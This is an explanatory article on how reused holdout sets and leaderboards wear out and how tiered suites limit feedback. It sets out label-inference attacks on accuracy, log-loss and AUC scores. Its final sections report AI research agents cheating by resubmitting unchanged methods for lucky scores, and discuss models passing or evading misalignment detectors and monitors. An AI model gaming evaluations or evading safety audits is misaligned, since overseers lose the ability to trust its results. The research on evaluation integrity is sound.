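# Tiered test suites: how limited feedback keeps a reused holdout set valid

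## Why a test set wears out when it is reused

A tiered test suite is a collection of tests, for a computer program or a machine-learning model, divided into groups that reveal different amounts to the developers. Developers can read the first group in full. The second group is hidden and returns only a short answer, such as a rounded score or a pass/fail verdict, and the third is not used until development ends. The Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings that ran from 2006 to 2009, already had most of this structure. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), Netflix published about 100 million ratings for training and kept about three million secret, half for a running leaderboard and half to decide the winner. The secret part was split because developers act on the scores they receive. Hidden tests give an unbiased estimate of quality the first time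 someone uses them, but the developers' next attempt is then partly based on results from the same tests that will score it.

In the oldest form of the idea, developers fit a model to a training set and measure it on a test set that played no role in the fitting. Woody Bledsoe of Sandia Labs may have been the first to do this. He used punch-card images of letters and digits from 50 writers, training his system on 40 of the writers and testing it on the other ten, where it got about 60% of the characters wrong. Many practitioners now also set aside a validation set to choose among versions of a model, and reserve the test set for the version they choose. Validation and test sets are both *holdout sets*, meaning data or tests that developers keep out of training and use to estimate how well a system does on new cases. The *analyst* is the person, team or AI agent that sends a *submission* (a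 model, a program or a list of predictions) for scoring and sees the feedback.

### What an untouched test set guarantees

Suppose a submission would pass a fraction p of all the cases it could ever meet. We can't observe p directly, so we estimate it with a holdout set of n tests drawn independently from those cases. The score is the fraction of the n tests that the submission passes. If the analyst finished the submission knowing nothing about these tests, the submission passes each one with probability p. The average score over all the test sets we might have drawn is then exactly p, which makes the score an unbiased estimate of p. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) likewise attributes the estimate's validity to the predictor being independent of the holdout data.

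An unbiased score can still be lucky or unlucky on a particular draw. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities that lie between 0 and 1, limits how far luck can carry it:

Pr( |score − p| > ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2ε²n)

The probability is over the draw of the tests, with the submission fixed. For 95% confidence, setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √( ln(2/0.05) / 2n ). With n = 1,000, ε is about 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points. A submission that scores 80% therefore has a true pass rate between 75.7% and 84.3%, with 95% confidence. Halving that margin requires four times as many tests.

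Most holdout sets have to score more than one submission. The union bound deals with this by simple addition, since the chance that at least one of several bad things happens is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, combine it with Hoeffding's inequality for k submissions fixed independently of the test set:

Pr( at least one of the k scores is off by more than ε ) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

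For k = 100 and n = 1,000, the same calculation gives ε = √( ln(200/0.05) / 2,000 ), or about 6.4 points. A hundredfold increase in submissions therefore widens the margin by about two points, because the margin depends on k only through its logarithm. A million submissions would raise the margin only to 9.4 points.

Adding tests lowers the risk of a misleading score much faster than adding submissions raises it. *Fundamentals of Learning* (2021), a set of lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, gives the example of choosing among ten settings of a model. With 1,000 validation examples, the probability that the chosen setting's score is off by more than five points is below 0.14. With 10,000 examples it is below 10⁻²⁰. The slides add that the bound is usually very loose, and that real data probably do not meet the assumption of independent draws. For software, the independence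 assumption deserves more attention than the looseness of the bound. Fifty tests that exercise the same function tend to pass or fail together and carry much less information than fifty unrelated ones, so the effective number of tests in a suite can be much smaller than its file count.

### Where the argument breaks

It is tempting to apply the 6.4-point figure to a hundred submissions that an analyst makes one after another over a month of work. The figure does not cover them. The second formula needs all hundred submissions to be settled without reference to the test set, and an analyst who reads each score before writing the next version has not done that. A request for feedback whose content depends on earlier feedback from the same holdout set is an *adaptive query*. Blum and Hardt write the situation as a rule A that turns the history into the next submission:

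fₜ = A( f₁, R₁, …, fₜ₋₁, Rₜ₋₁ )

where fₜ is submission t and Rₜ is the answer it received.

Suppose the analyst submits a program, learns that it passed 71% of the tests, and decides to rewrite the part that handles dates. Had the score been 74%, she would have left the dates alone and worked on speed. Her second program therefore depends on the first score, which depends on which tests happened to land in the holdout set. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a program that stays the same whichever tests are drawn, so it no longer applies to the second program's score.

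The bound cannot be rescued by applying the inequality only after the analyst has seen 71%, even though her second program is settled by then. The tests are no longer a fresh draw, because she knows that the first program passes 710 of the 1,000. A program written in light of that fact may do better on sets with that property than it would on new cases. Dwork and colleagues point out that each step of an analysis may be reliable for every fixed value of the earlier answers, but the analyst runs it on answers that came from the same data, so the guarantee for fixed values does not carry over.

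A second, more promising fix is to extend the union bound to every program the analyst *might* have sent, under every answer she might have received. With 1,000 tests, the first score can take 1,001 values, which allows up to 1,001 different second programs and about a million different third ones. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, describes this growth as an implicit and potentially very large multiple-comparisons problem, and calls it a "garden of forking paths", a phrase from the statisticians Gelman and Loken. Answers shorter than an exact score keep the number of possible programs down, which is the idea behind the description-length guarantees covered later.

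In theory, choosing submissions adaptively makes the error bound much worse. For k submissions fixed in advance and n test examples, the error grows like √(log k / n). For adaptive submissions, *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) gives a bound of order √(k/n) and describes the change as an exponential loss in k. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first expression by about 1.4 and the second by ten. An analyst can reach the second rate by recovering hidden labels from the scores, so the rate is not just the result of a weak proof. The hundredth score in an adaptive series may still be right, but the argument for fixed submissions no longer gives a reason to trust it. Whether ordinary developers do as much damage as a deliberate attacker can is an empirical question.

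Statisticians have long known that reusing a test set is risky. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman advise in their textbook that it should stay in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. Few people follow this advice. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* puts the number of evaluations on popular test sets in the tens of thousands, and its history of speech recognition describes how the habit forms. A US defence research programme of the 1980s graded its contractors on shared datasets. One participant in the field recalled that researchers who had at first objected to being tested twice a year ended up evaluating themselves every hour.

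Drawing new tests for every submission would also restore the guarantee, but it would take many more tests. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) calculates how many. If 100 submissions are fixed in advance, about 1,660 tests are enough to keep every error under five points with 95% confidence. If each submission adapts to the last and gets its own fresh set, the total is a hundred times that, about 166,000. This is seldom practical when a person must write and check the tests by hand. Any scheme that needs fewer tests has to reuse them, and then it matters how much each answer reveals about them.

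### Selection, adaptation and leakage

People often use "overfitting to the test set" for three different problems, and the remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Selection means scoring many fixed candidates and reporting the best. Each candidate's score is unbiased, but the highest score is biased upward because the winner is chosen partly by luck. If 100 submissions all guess at random on 1,000 yes/no tests, the best will typically score about 54%, though each has a true pass rate of 50%. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, illustrates the effect with a cartoon about jelly beans: a researcher who tests enough colours for a link to acne will eventually find one that looks statistically significant. The union bound fully covers this case because it holds for all the candidates at once, including whichever scores highest. The best submission's 4-point error is well within the 6.4-point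 margin.

Adaptation begins when a score influences what the analyst submits next, and even one round can mislead. In a 1983 simulation by the statistician Freedman, which Dwork and colleagues retell, an analyst fits an equation to data in which the variables have no relationship to the outcome. The analyst then drops the variables that look insignificant and fits the equation again to the same data. Relationships appear significant in the second fit even though none exist.

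Tuning a model's settings can be either selection or adaptation, depending on the procedure. The UBC slides treat it as a choice among k values and apply the union bound, while Dwork and colleagues give it as a prominent example of adaptive reuse. A grid of settings written down before any are scored is a fixed list, however long, but a search that uses each score to choose the next setting is adaptive.

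Leakage means that the test items or their answers have reached the analyst or the training data, which can happen without any feedback. Modern language models train on large crawls of the web, and *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that an evaluator neither knows nor controls what a model saw there. Limiting queries and rounding scores do not prevent this contamination, and even a test set that its owner runs only once offers no protection if its items were already in circulation. In their 1973 textbook, Duda and Hart used the phrase "training on the testing data" for refining a classifier many times in response to test results. This is adaptation, although a reader today would probably take the phrase to mean leakage.

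### Three tiers

An analyst developing a program needs feedback, so a tiered suite provides different tests for different purposes. The *public tier* consists of tests whose contents and results the analyst can read freely. The analyst uses it to learn what the task requires and to find bugs. A high score on it is weak evidence of how the program will perform on new cases, because the analyst could have written the program to fit those tests.

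The *private tier* consists of tests whose contents are hidden and which return only restricted feedback during development. It is meant to show whether gains on the public tier carry over to cases the analyst has not seen, and to help choose between versions. An ordinary validation set has a similar purpose but gives exact scores as often as anyone asks. The private tier still receives adaptive queries and still wears out, but its owner tries to slow this by revealing less in each answer or by answering less often.

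The *final tier* consists of hidden tests that return nothing during development and run once at the end. Its score is the one people should quote. The simple bounds apply again here, even to a submission that went through a thousand rounds of private feedback, because none of that feedback came from the final tier's tests. With 1,000 final tests, one submission gets the 4.3-point margin. If 100 competitors freeze their entries before the run, the 6.4-point margin covers them all, including the winner. These margins hold only if the two hidden tiers are separate draws and the final tier runs once. If the final tier contains near-copies of private tests, some of what the analyst learned from private feedback also applies to it. If competitors see their final scores, revise their entries and get another run, the final tier becomes a private one.

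Kaggle, which has hosted hundreds of machine-learning competitions, uses the same structure but shifts the names by one tier. **Its "public leaderboard" is the private tier, and its "private leaderboard" is the final tier.** The names differ because Kaggle's describe who can see the ranking while the competition runs, whereas the tier names describe what the analyst can see of the tests.

| Tier | What the analyst sees | What it is for | Nearest thing on Kaggle |
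|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Test contents and all results | Understanding the task, debugging | Labelled training data |
| Private | Restricted feedback only | Checking progress, choosing between versions | "Public leaderboard" |
| Final | Nothing until one run at the end | The score to report | "Private leaderboard" |

The match is not exact. In the competitions that Blum and Hardt describe, Kaggle publishes the test inputs and hides only the correct labels. In some more recent competitions, according to Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard*, Kaggle has also hidden the inputs and given participants only a few examples. Kaggle usually divides the test set between the two leaderboards at random, or by date for forecasting tasks, and does not mark which rows belong to which. It also limits how often a team may submit and, to some extent, how many digits of the score it releases.

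Kaggle's names differ from the tier names used here, which matters most when reading research on overfitting. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared public and final rankings across more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. The "public" rankings came from a holdout set that participants queried repeatedly without ever seeing its labels. A competitor who drops from Kaggle's public leaderboard to its private one has therefore dropped from the private tier to the final tier.

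## How scores reveal the hidden answers

An analyst can learn about the hidden labels by submitting predictions chosen purely to extract information, even though each score condenses thousands of labels into one number. Someone who does this can reach a high score on the private tier without any model of the task. The number of submissions needed depends mostly on the metric.

### Boosting random guesses

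Blum and Hardt describe an attack on accuracy scores that needs neither the training data nor the test inputs. Every label is 0 or 1, and the loss is the fraction of labels that a submission gets wrong. The analyst:

1. draws k vectors of random labels, as if flipping a coin for every test item;
2. submits each vector and notes its loss;
3. keeps the vectors whose loss is one half or less;
4. builds a final submission by taking the majority label among the kept vectors, separately for each item.

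The name "boosting attack" comes from boosting, a machine-learning technique that combines many weak predictors into a stronger one.

A rough calculation shows why the attack works. Suppose the leaderboard uses n labels. A random vector gets half of them right on average, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), and the attack keeps the luckier half of the vectors. If we treat the scores as normally distributed, the average accuracy of the kept vectors exceeds one half by

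a = 1/√(2πn)

The luck is spread evenly over the n labels, so each kept vector is right about any one of them with probability 1/2 + a. About k/2 vectors survive to vote on that label. The expected number of correct votes is above half by a·k/2, while the count varies randomly with a standard deviation of √(k/2)/2. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives

z = √( k / (πn) )

The majority is right with probability Φ(z), the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. For small z this is close to 1/2 + 0.4z, so the advantage over guessing is about 0.23·√(k/n). The advantage grows with √k because the signal in the vote is proportional to the number of voters, k, while the noise is proportional only to √k.

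With n = 4,000 and k = 400, each kept vector is right about 50.6% of the time, and about 200 of them vote. On a typical label we expect 101.3 correct votes, with a standard deviation of 7.1. That gives z = 0.178 and Φ(z) = 0.571, so the final submission should score about 57% on the leaderboard, although its true accuracy is 50%. Picking the best of the 400 random vectors would give about 52%. Doubling the advantage over 50% takes four times as many submissions, so 1,600 of them would bring the score to about 64%.

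The first 400 submissions do not depend on the scores, so the union bound covers them. Only the last one uses the feedback, and its error of 7 points is twice the 3.5-point margin the bound would give for 401 submissions fixed in advance. An organiser who watched for competitors reacting to each score would notice nothing until the final submission.

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the leaderboard. They rounded scores to five decimal places, as Kaggle did, and averaged five runs. The leaderboard gave a strongly biased estimate of the final submission's loss. On the other 8,000 labels the loss stayed near one half, because no score had depended on them. The attacker does not need to know which labels count, because the vote's guesses on the others are random.

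The original attack also wastes information by discarding vectors that score below chance, which are just as useful as those above chance once their labels are reversed. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* improves the attack by counting every vector's labels in the vote, with a weight that depends on the vector's score. By the same approximation as before, this raises z to √(k/n) and the example's score from 57% to about 62%.

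Tasks with more than two classes are harder to attack, because a random guess is right less often and a vote has to rule out more wrong answers. The same paper tested its methods on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark with 50,000 test images and 1,000 classes. The attacker started from a standard model that was about 75% accurate. The most effective strategy used the model's ranking of the classes, for instance by choosing only between its top two for each image, which makes the problem nearly binary. The best attack still inflated accuracy by only about 3% after 5,000 queries.

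With exact accuracy scores, an analyst can go further and recover every label with certainty. The simplest method is to submit any vector, then change one label at a time and see whether the score rises or falls. This takes n + 1 submissions for n binary labels. Better methods change many labels at once and need only on the order of n/log n submissions, a result that the same paper traces to the mathematicians Erdős and Rényi. No method can do much better, because each score carries limited information. A score on 4,000 binary labels has 4,001 possible values and so carries at most 12 bits, so determining all the labels takes at least 334 scores.

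### Decoding labels from log-loss

Many contests score probabilities instead of plain labels. A common metric is log-loss, the average over all test items of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the submission gave to the correct class. The analyst can choose the probabilities so that the total loss identifies the correct classes. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, illustrates this with two items and three classes. For the first item, the analyst submits the probabilities e⁻², e⁻¹ and the remainder, which give a loss of 2, 1 or 0.70 depending on the true class. For the second, e⁻⁸, e⁻⁴ and the remainder give a loss of 8, 4 or 0.02. The nine possible combinations have nine different totals. If the reported average is 3, the total is 6, and only 2 + 4 makes 6, so the first item must belong to class 1 and the second to class 2.

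For a larger test set, the analyst works in batches. Items already decoded get their known labels and add almost nothing to the loss. Items in later batches get a probability of 1/3 for each class, so each adds ln 3 whatever its true label. Subtracting these known amounts from the total loss leaves the loss on the current batch. The analyst then searches all possible labelings of the batch (729 for six items in three classes) for the one that gives this loss.

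The size of a batch is limited because two labelings can produce nearly the same loss. In one of Whitehill's examples with four items, two labelings gave losses of 1.18479 and 1.18488. He therefore searched at random for sets of probabilities that kept all the losses well apart. For six items he found a set with a minimum gap of 0.0015, but for seven he never found one with a gap above 0.0001. Batch size also has a theoretical limit. Contest platforms often reject probabilities below some small value such as 10⁻¹⁵, so the loss on any item is at most about 34.5, and the number of labelings that must fit into this range triples with each added item.

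Whitehill tried the attack in a 2017 Kaggle contest on classifying cervical scans. The first stage had 512 test images in three classes, and the leaderboard reported the log-loss on all of them. Competitors could submit up to five times a day. Without training a classifier, he decoded every label in fewer than 100 submissions and reached a loss of 0.00000. He ranked fourth of 848 because others had reached that score earlier.

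In the second stage the organisers enlarged the test set, but the leaderboard used only the original 512 images until the end, and Whitehill kept his perfect score for about two weeks. The final ranking used the whole set. He had submitted a probability of 1/3 for every class on the new images, which made up three quarters of the total, and he fell to 225th, still ahead of more than 600 contenders. The 512 decoded images lowered his average loss to about 0.82, compared with 1.10 for pure guessing.

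Later work replaced Whitehill's random search with exact constructions. *On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy* (2020) showed how to infer all the labels from a single score. Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2021), in *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores*, give a simple version for binary labels that assigns a different prime number to each item. With five items and the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, the analyst submits 2/3, 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 and 11/12 as the probabilities that each label is 1. Suppose the log-loss comes back as 0.747. Then

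3 × 4 × 6 × 8 × 12 × exp(−5 × 0.747) ≈ 165 = 3 × 5 × 11

Each factor on the left is one of the primes plus one. The primes on the right belong to the second, third and fifth items, so those items have label 1 and the others have label 0. Every whole number has only one prime factorisation, so no other labeling fits.

With unlimited numerical precision, one score would reveal the labels of a test set of any size. With ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, a single submission in the same paper's simulations recovered all the labels for up to 10 items but never for more than 47. Recovering the labels in batches again avoids this limit. At five labels per submission, the attack recovered all 25,000 labels of a film-review dataset in 5,000 submissions. A strict limit on submissions would therefore matter far more here than it did in Whitehill's contest.

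### Decoding labels from AUC

Many contests score yes/no tasks by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher predicted value than a randomly chosen negative one. Whitehill (2015), in *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests*, gives an example with four items, predictions of 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, and a reported AUC of 0.75.

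One positive and three negatives, or three positives and one negative, would make three positive-negative pairs, and no number of correctly ordered pairs out of three gives 0.75. There must be two of each, which makes four pairs with exactly one in the wrong order. From lowest to highest, the predictions rank the items as fourth, first, second, third. If the ranking were perfect, the fourth and first items would be negative and the second and third positive. The only way to get exactly one pair wrong is to swap the labels of the two middle items, so the labels must be 1, 0, 1, 0. The analyst would have learned less from a perfect AUC of 1, which is consistent with three different labelings.

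In a larger test set, a high AUC can still reveal some of the labels if the analyst knows how many positives and negatives there are. Whitehill's example has 45 negatives, 55 positives and an AUC of 0.985, so about 37 of the 2,475 positive-negative pairs are in the wrong order. A positive among the seven lowest-ranked items would rank below at least 38 negatives, which would create more than 37 misordered pairs, so all seven must be negative. By the same reasoning, the 17 highest-ranked items must be positive.

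Whitehill also tried using the AUC to improve all the predictions at once. The analyst lists every labeling consistent with the score, weights each by its probability under the model, and recalculates the probability of each label. In simulations with 16 items, one score improved the predictions slightly on average. The list soon becomes unmanageable, because the number of consistent labelings can grow exponentially with the size of the test set, as Whitehill proves. For 4,000 items and an AUC of 0.75, his lower bound is about 10¹⁷⁶. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so the analyst can't make each item contribute a distinct amount to the score, as in the log-loss attack. The proof covers only a single score, and Whitehill expected others to try attacks using several.

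### What rounding and submission limits achieve

Rounding scores does little to stop the boosting attack. Blum and Hardt prove that the √(k/n) advantage remains as long as reported losses are accurate to within 1/√n, which is about 0.016 for 4,000 labels. Kaggle's five decimal places meet this condition for any test set of up to ten billion labels, and reporting whole percentages would not protect a test set of 10,000 labels. The attack uses only whether each loss is above or below one half, so a one-bit answer can be enough.

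Exact attacks are more sensitive to rounding. Whitehill simulated a harder version of the log-loss attack, in which the leaderboard used 512 of 2,048 items and the attacker did not know which. The attacker probed four items at a time, and Whitehill measured the share of inferred labels that were correct, which would be 33.3% with guessing.

| Decimal places reported | Inferred labels that were correct |
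|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% |
| 2 | 47.8% |
| 3 | 59.4% |
| 4 | 78.7% |
| 5 | 93.6% |

These figures overstate how well rounding works, because the attacker never switched to smaller batches. In the original contest, which scored all 512 images, an analyst could have worked around two-decimal scores by probing one image at a time. Submitting probabilities of roughly 10⁻¹⁵, 3 × 10⁻⁸ and nearly 1 for that image, and 1/3 for every class of the others, would produce a score of 1.16, 1.13 or 1.10, depending on the true class. Rounding would have increased the number of submissions needed from fewer than 100 to 512. If the platform had refused probabilities below 0.01, the three scores would have differed by less than 0.01, and rounding would have hidden most of the difference.

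Random noise has a similar effect. *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (2021) extends label inference to squared error and several other losses. In it, Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues show that if noise can move a score by up to τ, the analyst can recover the labels with certainty if and only if any two labelings have scores at least 2τ apart. With more noise, the analyst therefore needs more extreme predictions or smaller batches. On a dataset of 2,201 Titanic passengers, recovering every label took about 220 queries with noise of 0.0001, and about 1,100 when the noise was as large as the losses themselves. The researchers recommend differential privacy as a rigorous defence. It adds enough noise to each answer that changing any one label would barely alter the probabilities of the possible answers.

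Submission limits cap k directly, but they work better against some attacks than others. At five a day, the 400 submissions in the boosting example would take 80 days. Allowing a quarter as many submissions would only halve the attacker's advantage. The random vectors are independent, so an attacker with 20 accounts could submit them all in four days. Whitehill notes that contestants had already evaded daily limits to tune models on a test set. Limits are less effective against the log-loss attack on the cervical scans, which stayed within the rules using a single account, and the AUC examples, which need only one score each.

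After the cervical-scan attack, Whitehill recommended that organisers rank contestants only on items that no earlier score had used, in effect a final tier. Whitehill (2018), the workshop version of *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, reports that some contests on the platform DrivenData instead decided their rankings on test items that had been available to contestants throughout.

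## What a pass/fail answer still gives away

The owner of a hidden test set can go further than rounding scores and report only whether a submission reached a pass mark. This slows the exact attacks. Each verdict carries at most one bit, so recovering 4,000 binary labels with certainty takes at least 4,000 verdicts, whereas with exact scores the minimum is 334. But an analyst can inflate a score without knowing every label. How well pass/fail answers protect the tests depends on where the pass mark is and who controls it.

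### A pass mark at chance level

The boosting attack still works when the pass mark is 50%, because it keeps exactly the vectors that pass. In the earlier example with 4,000 labels, 400 pass/fail answers therefore produce the same 57% score as 400 exact scores.

As with exact scores, the attack improves if the failures count too. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, reverses them and gives all k vectors an equal vote. By the same approximation as before, the majority is right on a given label with probability Φ(z), where

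z = √( 2k / (πn) )

For 400 verdicts on 4,000 labels, the formula gives a score of about 60%. The best use of 400 exact scores gave 62%, so showing only the verdict lowers the attacker's score by just two points or so. In Zheng's simulation with 1,000 labels, the score rose from 50% to about 80% within 1,000 submissions, and the formula gives 79%.

A pass mark well above chance stops the attack in this form. Random guesses on 4,000 labels have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so they will almost never reach 80%, and an analyst learns nothing from a verdict she can predict. She can get around this if she already knows some labels. Suppose the pass mark is 60% and she knows 800 labels. She answers those correctly and guesses the other 3,200, which gives 2,400 correct answers on average, or 60%. A pass now means that her guesses were luckier than average, so the attack works again on the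 unknown labels.

### Better than the best so far

Developers often want to know only whether their latest change helped. A private tier can tell them with one bit by comparing each submission with the analyst's previous best. If any improvement counts, however small, the analyst can still recover every hidden label by changing one prediction at a time. Suppose the six hidden labels are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. The analyst sees the answers in the third column but not the counts in the second.

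| Submission | Correct labels | Better than the best so far? | What the analyst learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 2 | First submission, sets the best | Nothing yet |
| 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 3 | Yes | Label 1 is 1 |
| 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 2 | No | Label 2 is 0 |
| 1 0 1 0 0 0 | 4 | Yes | Label 3 is 1 |
| 1 0 1 1 0 0 | 5 | Yes | Label 4 is 1 |
| 1 0 1 1 1 0 | 4 | No | Label 5 is 0 |
| 1 0 1 1 0 1 | 6 | Yes | Label 6 is 1 |

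A "no" is as useful as a "yes", because changing a binary label always turns a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. The method needs no more submissions than it did with exact scores, but no other method can do much better with one-bit answers. Recovering 4,000 labels at five submissions a day would take more than two years. A submission limit therefore protects the full set of labels fairly well, though it leaves time for a boosting attack.

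Publishing only ranks doesn't prevent the attack. Zheng considers a leaderboard that ranks each account by its best score and shows nothing else. The attacker opens two accounts, submits a random guess from one, then changes one label and submits the result from the other. The attacker then uses whichever account is behind to submit the leader's labels with one further change, trying different labels until that account takes the lead. Each change of lead confirms one more correct label, and the attacker repeats the process until reaching a perfect score.

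Requiring each improvement to exceed a margin blocks single flips if the margin is large enough. Blum and Hardt's Ladder has a version that sets its own margin, but Zheng climbed that too, by swapping a 1 and a 0 in each submission, which can correct two labels at once. Capping the number of improvements also works. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) give AI research agents the pass/fail answer without a margin but end each run after 50 queries or seven improvements. On a validation set of 5,000 examples, someone flipping one label at a time would gain 0.12 percentage points from the six improvements left after the first submission.

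### Choosing the pass mark

If the analyst can set the pass mark, she can recover an exact score by binary search. Suppose a program passes 713 of 1,000 tests. She asks whether it passes at least 500 (yes), then at least 750 (no), then at least 625 (yes), halving the range of possible scores each time. Ten answers are enough to distinguish the 1,001 possible scores. An evaluation script that takes the minimum accuracy as a setting would allow this, and every attack that needs exact scores would then work with ten times as many queries.

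A fixed mark is safer, but an analyst who knows some labels can move her own score instead. Say the mark is 600 out of 1,000, she knows 200 of the labels, and she wants to know how many of the other 800 her new model gets right. She submits the model's predictions on the 800 and answers exactly j of the 200 correctly. The submission passes if the model's count plus j is at least 600. By varying j, she can find any count from 400 to 599 in eight submissions.

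*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) uses the same idea in a proof. An analyst faces a leaderboard that responds only to improvements. She mixes the quantity she wants to measure with a known constant, then lowers the constant step by step until the leaderboard responds. The step at which this happens gives her the quantity. Each measurement also lowers the best loss on the leaderboard, which limits how many she can make. At a precision of one percentage point, the proof allows about 33 measurements.

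A leaderboard with several criteria gives the analyst more ways to extract information. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies one that lets users weight the criteria as they like and names only a model that is approximately the best under those weights. The analyst submits two models that are identical except that one carries the unknown quantity and the other carries a threshold she chose. The winner shows which is larger, which completes one step of a binary search. For the next step, she designs a new pair that beats all earlier submissions under a different weighting.

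Allouah and Duchi prove that judging submissions on multiple criteria can make naming a winner require as large a test set as answering arbitrary adaptive queries. For k submissions at a fixed accuracy, the test set must grow like √k once there are on the order of log k criteria. The bound describes the worst case, and they leave open how often ordinary development comes near it.

### Retrying until something passes

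A false pass does not require an attack. Suppose the mark is 80% on 1,000 tests, and a program has a true pass rate of 77.8%, which the owner considers too low. By luck, it will reach the mark about 5% of the time. If a developer submits 20 such programs, each with independent luck, the chance of at least one false pass is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The chance exceeds one half at the fourteenth attempt.

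Real attempts are seldom independent. If a suite has fixed tests and no randomness, an unchanged program gets the same verdict every time, and 20 similar programs will mostly fail the same tests. The calculation fits best when chance affects each attempt separately, because the suite draws new tests or because the model or its grader gives variable answers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, caught AI agents trying to exploit this randomness. The agents' task was to find training methods that made other models safer. They cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 monitored runs, and one of the main ways was to resubmit an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

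The owner can allow for retries by raising the pass mark. Dividing the 5% risk among 20 attempts leaves 0.25% for each, which requires a mark about 3.7 points above the bad program's true rate instead of 2.2. By the union bound, this works even if the attempts aren't independent. The developer can also revise the program after each failure, as long as testing stops at the first pass. Until then every answer has been "fail", so the developer could have written all 20 programs in advance.

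If testing continues after a pass, the number of possible programs grows exponentially. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, consider developers who keep updating medical software and need each update approved using the same test set. Each update can pass or fail, and the next one can depend on the result, so T updates give 2ᵀ − 1 possible hypotheses to test. For 20 updates that is just over a million, and dividing the risk equally among them would raise the pass mark to about 7 points above the bad program's true rate.

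Feng and colleagues, several of whom work at the US Food and Drug Administration, consider this correction too strict. Their procedures reuse an approved update's error allowance for later updates and account for the similarity between successive versions. In their experiments, they controlled false approvals and approved substantially more good updates than earlier methods.

Small losses can also add up across approvals. If each version may be slightly worse than the one it replaces, ten updates can lose half a point each, or five points in total. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. In its simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under approval policies that had no guaranteed error rate.

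### Retraining until a safety audit passes

A developer who retrains an AI model after every failed safety audit is also retrying until something passes. If the audit passes 5% of unsafe models and all 20 versions are unsafe, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, assuming the audit results are independent. But how far we should trust a model that passed also depends on how many of the candidates were safe.

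*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025), a LessWrong post by Matt MacDermott, argues that retrying can be useful for this reason. A misalignment detector tests whether an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. In his example, 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model, and the detector passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones and 90 of the 900 misaligned ones would pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer discards each model that fails and tries another idea at random, the chance is the same for the first model to pass, however many attempts it took.

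MacDermott contrasts this with training against the detector, in which the developer adds a term to the training objective that penalizes the model for failing the detector. He assumes that every misaligned model that fails is very similar to a misaligned model that passes. Training would then probably make small changes that avoid detection, leaving about 10% of the resulting models aligned. He presents this as an intuition, because the outcome depends on the path training takes.

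He compares the methods to two ways of looking for a French speaker by asking people to translate a phrase. Stopping strangers in the street works well, but announcing the phrase and a large prize beforehand does not, because anyone can look up the translation.

The 50% figure assumes the ideas are independent. A commenter on the post expected them to be correlated, since alignment might be easy, in which case many ideas work, or hard, in which case almost none do. Suppose it is equally likely that 20% of the ideas work or that none do. The average is still 10%, but retrying until a pass now gives an aligned model only 35% of the time. If the first pass comes after ten failures, the chance is 19%, because the failures are evidence that none of the ideas work. An auditor therefore needs to know how many attempts came before the pass.

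The argument also holds only if the developer doesn't use the failures to choose the next idea. MacDermott acknowledges that developers normally do use validation results this way, but says that overfitting has been much less of a problem in practice than with training. A bare "fail" gives the developer little guidance. But if the audit also reports which questions the model failed, the developer can write training examples that resemble them, which comes close to training against the detector by hand.

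A weak detector helps little even with random retries. MacDermott considers a case in which 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones. A model that passes then has a 2% chance of being aligned. Several detectors would help if their errors were independent. In the original example, passing two detectors with independent errors would raise the chance from 50% to 90%.

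*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, accepts that training on a test can make it less informative but denies that this settles the matter. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a passing model is aligned:

odds after a pass = [ P(pass if aligned) / P(pass if misaligned) ] × odds before the test

Training on the test may lower the ratio in brackets while raising the odds before the test. If this training made every model pass and 60% of them aligned, the result would be better than MacDermott's 50%. The reply suggests that this is most likely early in training, before a model's values have settled and before it can fake the test. It also notes that retries cost money. In MacDermott's example, 18% of models pass, so the developer needs between five and six full training runs on average.

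*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* likewise argues that training on imperfect measures of good behaviour can produce good behaviour, and cites the fairly well-aligned conduct of current language models. Neither post shows that training would raise the share of aligned models enough to make up for a less informative test. MacDermott's distinction is sound for random, independent retries, but is less reassuring when a developer learns from each audit.

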